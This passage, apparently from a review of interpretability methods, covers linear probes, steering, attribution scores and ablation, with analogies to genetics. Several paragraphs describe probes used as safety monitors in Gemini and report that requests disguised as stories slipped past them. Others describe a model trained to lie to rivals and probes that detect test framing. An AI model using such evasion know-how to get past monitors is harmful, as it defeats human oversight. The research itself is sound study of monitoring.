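Suppose that a layer has one direction for feature x and another for feature y. The features are independent, and each is on in 5% of inputs. The label is their exclusive-or, which the network never computes. A linear probe fitted by least squares is then the additive fit from before, 0.005 + 0.9x + 0.9y. If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the probe is wrong only when both features are on, which happens in one input in 400. Now take the same probe to data where each feature is on half the time:

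| | Each feature on 5% of the time | Each feature on half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original probe | 99.75% | 75% |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.997 | 0.5 |
| Variance explained by a refitted linear regression | 89.5% | 0% |

The probe's weight for x is the average effect of x on the label. It falls from 0.9 to 0 because y is on more often, although the network has not changed. The network has not computed the exclusive-or, so it cannot be using it, and only the probe adds up evidence.

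Conversely, a linear probe can work perfectly on a property that no sum could produce. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models prompts that state the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The bit is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which way the rule runs. In one model, a linear probe for the bit was at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers. The layers in between must have combined the two facts nonlinearly and stored the result in a form that a linear probe can read.

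Refitting the probe on data where all four combinations of x and y are equally common can tell these cases apart. On such data, no threshold on a weighted sum of x and y predicts their exclusive-or correctly more than 75% of the time, so a probe that does much better must be reading something else in the activations, though the network might not use it. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in language models. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, a probe could read either a plain feature or an exclusive-or, but the probe's largest weight was 4 for the feature and 13.3 for the exclusive-or. If y is always off in the training data, the two labels are identical, and a penalty on large weights favours the plain feature. This may be one reason probes often work on new data despite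 the ambiguity.

### What control tasks rule out

A probe with thousands of weights might learn by itself that "walk" is a verb, using activations that identify the word but contain no information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to parts of speech. Researchers assign each distinct word a random part of speech and train a second probe on these labels. The original probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy minus the second probe's accuracy. High selectivity rules out the explanation that the probe memorized a label for each word.

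Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two measures of a word's place in a sentence's structure. A word's identity is so easy to read from the residual stream that the probe learned random labels for words better than the true ones. But selectivity for both measures rose steadily as the model trained.

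Shuffling the labels of individual inputs is a much weaker control, because no probe can predict random labels on inputs it has not seen. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task was 69% to 91% with real labels and 33% with shuffled ones. This result rules out some errors in the testing procedure, such as test labels leaking into the training data, but the probe could still be using a shortcut.

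A useful control has to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between activations and labels.

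The exclusive-or probe would pass a shuffled-label control. With shuffled labels, a probe can do no better than always answering "no", which is correct for 90.5% of inputs, well below the 99.75% reached with the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. The example suggests the weaker conclusion that the activations contain information that predicts the property on this data.

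A linear probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden coordinates through a fixed nonlinear function into a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. When they reversed the regression to predict the activations from the coordinates, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's activations, compared with 99% in a network trained to output them, with a penalty on large weights. A high value in this reverse test shows that the property is not a minor part of the representation, but a property with a low value may still be important, since Salfati found that later layers can depend on directions with very little variance.

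### Probes on changed data

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early probes for true statements failed on simple negations. Those probes had probably learned features that only correlated with truth in the training data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency scored 37.9% lower on texts outside the training distribution. They appear to have relied on the texts' language and topic.

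If such a correlation is perfect, we cannot tell from the training data which property a probe measures. Jayabahu's main experiment used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals the false answer every time, then fitted a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only, where the bit and the required answer are always the same. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, which means it ranked them almost exactly backwards.

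A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the required answer and whether the user is a rival, so no weighted sum of those two could have given this result. The activations therefore still contained information about the truth, though the new probe may have been reading only a copy of the bit from the prompt. It also had more training data.

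The meaning of a direction can also change within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions. They included prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite, to separate truth from the answer the model would give. They then replayed a conversation in which the model had made claims about the spiritual power of chakras. After that, false answers to questions about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while basic science questions kept roughly their original scores. The model's own answers about chakras went from 78% correct to 0%. They tested only a few conversations, but the result shows that even a carefully fitted direction can depend on context.

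Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives perhaps the closest parallel to an average effect measured in one population. Several groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. They subtract the mean activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the mean on prompts that announce a test. Noël kept the tasks the same and varied only this framing, in 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same framing on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the directions are identical. Directions built from different framings had an average similarity of 0.37. Across four sizes of the same model, the correlation between size and the probe's score ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the framing. Which model was used accounted for only 0.8% of the variance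 in the scores.

When a probe fails on new data, researchers can refit it on that data to check whether the information is still present. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Refitted probes worked well on datasets where the original ones had failed, so the information was still present, but the relation between the activations and correctness had changed.

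But a refitted probe may measure something different from the original. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a system prompt for one model. Probes refitted to each version had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, fitted under another prompt and left unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986.

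Some probes do transfer. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model mixes up which obligation belongs to which person or thing in its prompt. In all six models tested, a probe predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did. Without refitting, it kept that advantage with new vocabulary, new distracting text and a different amount of competing information. Successful transfer rules out shortcuts that depend on correlations absent from the new data, but not shortcuts that work in both datasets. The exclusive-or probe, for instance, would be right on 99.96% of inputs in a new dataset where each feature is on 2% of the time. A transfer test would expose the probe's error only if the test included enough inputs with both features on.

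### Features that are not single directions

A successful probe can also give a misleading picture of how a network represents a property. Some models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. If the seven points are evenly spaced, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a yes/no probe for each day would be perfect. A researcher might conclude from these probes that each day has its own direction, and miss the circle. A linear probe for the number of the day, from 1 to 7, would explain only 66% of the variance in that number if the days were equally common, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between two neighboring points on the circle.

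Researchers have found several such shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe curved arrangements of colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the model it studies places character counts along a rippled curve, because one dimension is not enough to keep different counts distinguishable. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered a map of the night sky from the residual streams of several large models, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees in the better cases.

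These shapes matter to the models' behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the models' outputs changed smoothly. Pushing activations far along a single probe's direction would instead take them off the curve, into a region where the network's activations rarely or never fall.

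### Does moving along the direction change behaviour?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem the fact that probes detect correlations, which are not necessarily causes. The usual test for causation is *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and observing the output. A probe's own direction is often a poor choice for steering. For example, if one activation contains the property plus an unrelated signal, and another contains only the unrelated signal, the best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel that signal. Steering along the probe's direction then raises the first activation and lowers the second, although the property itself affects only the first.

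The difference between the average activations with and without the property avoids this problem, because the unrelated signal has the same average in both groups. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the best probe and this *mean difference* in three language models. They adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, pushing along the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as pushing along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. Across layers, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

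Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a property, since the researcher may have steered in the wrong direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a probe for correct answers into an intervention, including the mean difference. None consistently improved the answers, though the tests were small, with as few as 12 tasks. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering along a direction did not correct a model's medical errors, but erasing that direction reduced its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the direction was involved in the task.

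Removing a direction can make it seem less important than it is. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction was enough to change the language in which a model wrote, but removing it often left the model still able to write in that language. Other directions probably carry some of the same information and mask the removal, much as a duplicate gene can hide the loss of a working copy.

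Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally uses the property the probe predicts. In the exclusive-or example, moving along the probe's direction raises both x and y. If the network uses either feature, its output may change, even though the network does not compute the exclusive-or. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) addresses this by breaking the probe into learned features and comparing those that matter to the probe with those that the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features on both lists changed the model's output far more often than removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour.

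The evidence that a model uses a direction is strongest when the direction both transfers and steers the model's output. *Legible Failures* comes close to providing such evidence. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the one the model was about to give, the researchers shifted the activations towards the probe's answer, without consulting the correct one. Accuracy rose in all eight models. This would be hard to explain if the probe were reading a correlate that had no effect on the models' answers. The result still does not show that the models arrived at the answer by adding up evidence, because the probe and the intervention both act after that computation.

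### When prediction is enough

A monitor that flags dangerous requests may be useful even without evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects, just as a breeder can predict the next generation without knowing how the genes interact. Probes need little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, its main language model.

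A probe used as a monitor still has to predict well on the inputs it will receive. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks within very long prompts, where the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones in the average. Kramár and colleagues reduced the miss rate on very long prompts to 3%, without training on long prompts, with a nonlinear probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

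People who want to misuse a model also choose their inputs, so combinations that are rare in ordinary traffic may be common in attacks. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise harmful requests as part of a story, the improved probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a monitor, missed 21%. An attacker who knew the exclusive-or probe's flaw could turn both features on every time, and the probe would misclassify all of those inputs.

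## What do attribution scores for inputs show?

When a language model classifies a film review as positive, a researcher may want to know how much each word contributed. Attribution methods give every input a score, and many of them make the scores add up to the output. If the inputs interact, each one may have no true share of the output, just as no part of Lewontin's wall was the work of one man alone. The method still divides the credit among them, and the scores depend on the rule it uses.

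### Three rules for dividing an output

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

score of x_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

*Integrated gradients* uses the average slope along a straight line. The line runs to the actual input from a *baseline*, which stands for an input without information. With a baseline of zero,

score of x_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(tx) dt.

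The *Shapley value* comes from game theory. Starting at the baseline, we switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time and record how much the output changes when we switch x_i. The Shapley value of x_i is the average of this change over every possible order of switching the inputs.

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 1, because the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. Both inputs equal t on that line, so the slope is t, which averages ½ as t goes from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages the effect of switching x₁ on first, which is 0, and switching it on second, which is 1, so it is also ½. The scores for x₂ are the same by symmetry. For f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, the slope with respect to each input is always ½, so all three methods give each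 input ½.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Change if we set x₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore can't distinguish an interaction from a sum. Any method has this problem if its scores add up to the output and it gives interchangeable inputs equal scores, because two such inputs must then each score 0.5 when the output is 1.

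Gradient times input does distinguish the two functions, and in this table it correctly predicts the effect of removing x₁. The prediction is correct because each function is a straight line in x₁ when x₂ is fixed. The same kind of prediction was wrong for the single neuron considered earlier, where the local slope predicted a drop of 2 but the actual drop was 1.

The last function is the exclusive-or. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each of its inputs a score of zero, although removing either input raises the output from 0 to 1. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) explains how an input's effects can cancel in this way. An input's Shapley value is the sum of its own effect, half of each pairwise interaction involving it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. In the exclusive-or, each input's own effect is 1 and the interaction is −2, so the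 Shapley value is 1 + ½(−2) = 0. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that an input is irrelevant.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If we use (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values assign the whole output of x₁x₂ to x₁. In genetics, the effect of a single allele likewise depends on the reference genotype.

### Averaging over the other inputs

With n inputs, the Shapley value of x_i is a weighted average of its effect over all sets of the other inputs that might already be on, where a set of s inputs has weight s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!. Averaging over genetic backgrounds can give the same value. Suppose that each of the other inputs is on independently with probability p. The mean effect of switching on x_i is then its average effect in a population where every allele frequency is p. A set of s inputs occurs with probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, and averaging this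 over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley weight. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect, averaged again over all allele frequencies. For x₁x₂, the average effect of x₁ is p, so its Shapley value is the mean of p from 0 to 1, which is ½.

A related score, the *Banzhaf value*, fixes p at ½, as in a cross between two inbred lines. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both describe a "population" of partly erased copies of one input, such as a film review with words missing, whereas an average effect in genetics describes differences between real individuals.

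Integrated gradients matched the Shapley values in the table because all three functions are linear in each input. The two methods can differ on other functions. For example, x₁²x₂ has the same outputs as x₁x₂ whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, so its Shapley values are still ½ each. But integrated gradients gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, because it also uses the outputs for intermediate values. If an input records whether a word is present, the network never receives intermediate values in ordinary use.

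Shapley values are also not the best additive fit. If we use scores of ½ and ½ to predict x₁x₂, the predictions for the four combinations are 0, ½, ½ and 1, whereas the actual outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. With all four equally common, these predictions capture 33% of the variance, compared with 67% for the best additive fit.

Averaging over the other inputs can completely hide an input's effect. A *partial dependence plot* shows the output at each value of one input, averaged over the other inputs in the data. Liu and Hiabu simulated the function x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), with independent inputs and with 1 + x₃ averaging zero. The function's plot for x₁ is therefore flat, and the plots for all the models they fitted were nearly flat. Given the variances they chose, functions of single inputs account for only about 10% of the variance in the output, all of it from x₃.

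### Recovering gene effects from gradients

An average discards the differences between backgrounds, which is where the interactions appear. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) uses both the average and the differences, in the experiment on simulated genotypes mentioned earlier. The researchers simulated 10,000 individuals with one copy of each of 64 genes and five independent traits. Writing the two alleles at each locus as −1 and 1, they calculated each trait as

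P = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j,

where the second sum runs over 32 pairs of loci, so that each locus interacts with only one other. The additive shares of the five traits were 100%, 79%, 51%, 40% and 12%.

The researchers made the task easy for the network. The traits had no environmental noise, the loci had no linkage disequilibrium, every allele had a frequency of one half, and there were far more individuals than interacting loci. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons predicted the traits of 1,500 test individuals almost perfectly, explaining 99.7% of the variance in the additive trait and 97.0% in the most epistatic one. They also used the test individuals to decide when to stop training, but that is unlikely to have changed such high figures much.

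If the network has learned the formula, its slope for locus i in one individual should be

∂P/∂x_i = β_i + β_ij x_j.

Let p_j and q_j be the frequencies of the two alleles at locus j. Across individuals,

mean slope = β_i + β_ij(p_j − q_j)

variance of the slope = 4p_j q_j β_ij².

When both frequencies are one half, the slope's mean is the additive effect β_i and its variance is the squared interaction β_ij². The network's mean slopes closely matched the true additive effects for all five traits, including the one with an additive share of only 12%. Arcadia Science points out that an ordinary linear regression could also have found these effects.

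The variances were more informative. They followed the squared interactions closely but were about 20% too small. A locus with a high variance probably interacts with another locus, so a researcher can find candidates without testing every pair. To find the partners, the researchers compared the mean slope at locus i between individuals with x_j = 1 and individuals with x_j = −1. Half the difference estimates β_ij. Across all 2,016 pairs, this method recovered the 32 true interactions at about 0.86 times their actual size and gave values near zero for most of the others.

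Arcadia Science suspects that *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training, caused the underestimates. It seems to have shrunk the interactions more than the additive effects. Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74, so the variances were slightly larger than expected from the pairwise estimates. Small false interactions could explain the difference.

The slopes also give an estimate of the network's additive share. At allele frequencies of one half, V_A is the sum of the squared mean slopes, and V_I is half the sum of the slopes' variances, because each interaction affects the slopes at two loci. If the variances were estimated at 0.8 times their true values, the estimated share for the most epistatic trait would rise from 12% to about 15%.

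At other frequencies, the mean slope includes part of the interaction, as any average effect does. If one allele at locus j has a frequency of 0.9, the slope has a mean of β_i ± 0.8β_ij, and its variance is only 0.36β_ij². The sign depends on how we code the alleles.

The method could have failed, because the network only received inputs of −1 and 1, and many functions with different slopes have the same values at those points. But as Arcadia Science explains in a companion article, the gradient-times-input scores must add up exactly to the output, because the network has no constant terms and its activation function is a straight line on each side of zero. This is true even before training, so it isn't evidence of what the network has learned. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives identical scores, because the slopes in such a network stay the same along a line from zero, although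 the article contrasts the method with integrated gradients as an approximate one.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with enough noise that genes accounted for only a quarter of the variance in each trait:

| Additive share of genetic variance | Variance explained by the network | Most that additive effects could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| 79% | 15.4% | 19.7% |
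| 51% | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 12% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

For the second trait, the network predicted less well than a perfect additive model would have. Its pairwise estimates still followed the true interactions, but they were smaller and included more false ones. So a network that is no more accurate than an additive model may still have learned some interactions. The mean slopes also still followed the additive effects, at about 45% of their true size, but the variances became much less reliable.

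Averaging the estimates from 25 networks removed most of the false interactions. However, the published code drew new noise for every network, which is like measuring each individual 25 times. Averaging 25 such measurements would raise the genetic share of the variance from 25% to 89%. Training 25 networks on a single set of noisy measurements would probably help less.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

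*Integrated Hessians* score pairs of inputs by applying integrated gradients twice. For x₁x₂, the first application gives x₁ a score of x₁x₂/2. The second divides that score between the two inputs, so at (1, 1) the pair (x₁, x₂) gets ¼ and x₁ keeps ¼ as its own effect. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, the pair gets 0. The scores therefore distinguish the two functions, but they still include an individual effect for x₁ in x₁x₂, even though x₁ has no effect alone.

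The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network built from straight-line pieces. So researchers have to replace the activation functions with smooth curves before using it. Arcadia Science's approach avoids this problem by comparing slopes between individuals.

Another approach is to fit a simpler model to the network's outputs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, divide the range of each input into bins and fit

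f = μ + Σ m_j(x_j) + Σ g_jk(x_j, x_k) + remainder

by least squares. They then centre the tables so that each pairwise table g_jk has only what the single-input tables m_j and m_k can't explain. The strength of an interaction is the typical size of the values in g_jk. This is statistical epistasis, so it changes with the frequencies of the inputs.

On synthetic data and small to medium-sized tables of real data, Kim and colleagues recovered known interactions more accurately than methods that estimate Shapley interactions by random sampling. They consider their method best suited to scientific and engineering data, not to images or text. Their definition of the true interactions works only for independent inputs. It takes the mean output at each pair of input values, then subtracts the overall mean, μ, and the main effect of each input, which is calculated from the mean output at that input's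 value alone. If the output is x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁, both main effects are x₁ − μ, so the definition gives an interaction of μ − x₁ for a function that has none.

Correlated inputs can make even an additive explanation ambiguous. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) notes that two additive models can be about equally accurate and still assign different effects to the same input. In its benchmark, the models disagreed mainly at extreme values, where there was little data.

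Liu and Hiabu propose a model, Tensor Separation Learning, that adds up a few products, each containing one function per input. Averaging a product over all the inputs but one gives that input's function times a constant, so the average keeps the function's shape unless the constant is zero. The constant was zero in the x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) example, so the plot was flat. To prevent this, they write each term as the difference between two products whose factors are all positive.

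Their model was the most accurate of the interpretable models on 5 of 27 prediction tasks, while an older model built from products was the most accurate on 13. It did especially well on data about social mobility, with a typical error of 9.5, compared with 17.7 to 21.7 for models based on decision trees. Those data are known to be multiplicative, which suits a model built from products.

Products can also create patterns that are not in the data. In a model of Californian house prices, the first term had peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. It therefore predicted high prices in an area of inland desert where its longitude and latitude factors were both high, and a second term had to cancel the error. Liu and Hiabu also warn that different sets of factors can fit equally well, so a fitted set may not match the underlying mechanism.

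### Interactions among hundreds of words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Replacing "never" with a blank makes the sentence negative, but a method that scores words separately gives both "never" and "fails" positive scores and misses their joint effect. A text of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and more than four million triples, so *SPEX* makes the search for joint effects manageable by assuming that only a few combinations matter.

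SPEX replaces many sets of words with blanks and records the output each time. It chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each combination of words produces a characteristic pattern of rises and falls in the output across the runs, so SPEX can identify the important combinations without testing them all.

Kang and colleagues then predicted the outputs for random sets of blanks, in which each word or sentence had an even chance of remaining. The share of variance explained by single inputs is therefore an additive share at frequencies of one half. For film reviews, the output was a small model's score for "positive". For two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, it was based on the log probability of the answer that a Llama model had given to the full text. The models explained these shares of the variance:

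| Inputs | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fours | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – | 93% |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | – | – | – | 71% |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | – | – | 58% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 53% | – | – | – | 63% |

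A dash means that fitting every combination would have taken too much computation. Single words were nearly sufficient for short reviews but not for questions that require several facts. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from up to three sentences. If an output appeared only when all three sentences were present, its additive share would be 3/7, or 43%. The 38% for short HotpotQA texts is close to this, though other patterns of interaction could also produce 38%.

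Shapley values did much worse. In 11 of the 17 groups of texts that Kang and colleagues tested, predictions from Shapley values were less accurate than a constant prediction. This is partly because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the outputs for texts with blanks.

These percentages apply to texts with about half their words or sentences missing, which the models rarely receive in practice. Like the additive share of a trait, they also depend on the scale of measurement.

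SPEX needs many model runs to explain a single text. It used about 21,500 runs for a text with 12 to 36 inputs, 31,500 for one with 93 to 215 inputs and 43,000 for the longest reviews. (With 11 inputs or fewer, there are at most 2,048 possible sets of blanks, so a researcher could run them all.) Testing every combination of up to five inputs in a text with 100 inputs would take far more, about 79 million runs.

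*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The method fits a collection of decision trees to the outputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. For a text with 100 inputs, the paper's experiments would use about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. The resulting explanations were 15–25% more accurate than the best additive ones, and about 200 terms were enough. The additive explanations stopped improving with more runs, so a lack of data did not limit them.

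ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in film reviews and image captions. When a combination of inputs had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the combinations formed by leaving out one of its inputs did too. This pattern can arise even when no input has an effect on its own. If the inputs are recoded from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, the function x₁x₂ from the start of this section has equal coefficients for x₁, x₂ and their interaction, although neither input does anything alone. An exclusive-or, in the same coding, has a coefficient only for the pair. The pattern therefore suggests that the models' interactions resemble AND more than exclusive-or. In simulations where only groups of five inputs had an effect, the decision trees performed poorly.

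Human annotations provide some outside evidence. People had marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX found more of these sentences than other interaction methods did. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list sentences, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right information but not that the model combined it in the way the interactions imply. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

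A stronger check is to change the input and see whether the output changes as the scores predict. Kang and colleagues tried this with a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The last sentence of the puzzle warned that pulling the lever might cause strain, which should have made the right answer easier. The Shapley values were most negative for words such as "pulling" and "lever" but positive for the words around them. SPEX, by contrast, gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, as expected from the SPEX scores.

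## What do ablation and activation patching miss when components interact?

Researchers test how much a component inside a network matters by ablating it or replacing its activation with one from another input, much as they test part of a prompt by deleting it. These tests change what the network computes, so they give more direct evidence of causes than a probe does. But researchers usually change one component at a time, and the results can be badly misleading when components interact.

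Suppose that either of two attention heads can copy a name to the output, and that one copy is enough. The score of the correct answer is then:

| | Head 2 removed | Head 2 intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Head 1 removed** | 0 | 1 |
| **Head 1 intact** | 1 | 1 |

Removing either head alone from the intact network has no effect, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. But removing both destroys the behaviour. The joint damage is 1 and the separate damages are 0, so the interaction is +1 when we measure damage. Damage is a fall in the score, so the interaction is −1 when we measure the score instead.

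Geneticists have the same problem when they knock out a gene that has a working duplicate. If losing either gene alone is harmless but losing both is fatal, they call the pair *synthetic lethal*. Each single knockout shows zero effect because it is compared with the intact organism, where the other gene still works. Averaged over all four combinations of present and absent, each gene or head has an effect of ½.

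Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that redundancy undermines a common standard for explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020. Under this standard, removing the components identified as important should do substantial damage, and removing the others should do little. If two heads are redundant, each looks unimportant when removed alone, even though the pair looks important when both are removed.

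The pair of weight rows that Tzanakakis and colleagues found in DNABERT-2 is an extreme case. Removing one row raised the model's loss by 0.02 and removing the other raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.04, about 70 times the sum of the separate increases. When they suppressed both rows by half, the interaction was only 0.05. That is less than a thirtieth of its full size, whereas an interaction proportional to the product of the two changes would have fallen to a quarter. An experiment that used only weak interventions could therefore have missed it.

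### What to put in a component's place

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset instead of with zero. This is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs naturally.

Zero ablation and patching can give very different results even when components don't interact. Suppose a component's activation is 10 on a true statement and 8 on a false one, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the output. Patching the value from the true statement into a run on the false one raises the output by 2. Zero ablation on the false statement lowers it by 8. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other, because patching depends on the difference in activation between two prompts and zero ablation depends on the activation's absolute level.

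### A circuit with backups

Much of the evidence on interacting components comes from one task in GPT-2 small, called *indirect object identification*. The model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure the margin between the model's scores for the two names, in the raw units called *logits*. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a *circuit* for this task, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. It has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

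| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" appears twice |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Matter more when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push down the name that other heads are copying |

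Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they removed the name movers as a group and then examined the other heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

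They then removed the name movers while holding the backups at their values from the intact network. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output had been keeping it high.

### Self-repair

Also in 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each layer added directly to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least that much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

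The later layers partly compensated in two ways. In some examples, a later attention layer added more to the answer's score after an earlier one was ablated. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, also lowered it less when it was already reduced. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off.

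Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so it can't be the full explanation. They speculated that training itself might sometimes break components and so favour networks that still work without them, but did not test this.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the network usually does not react to damage, despite what the term "self-repair" suggests. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct answer.

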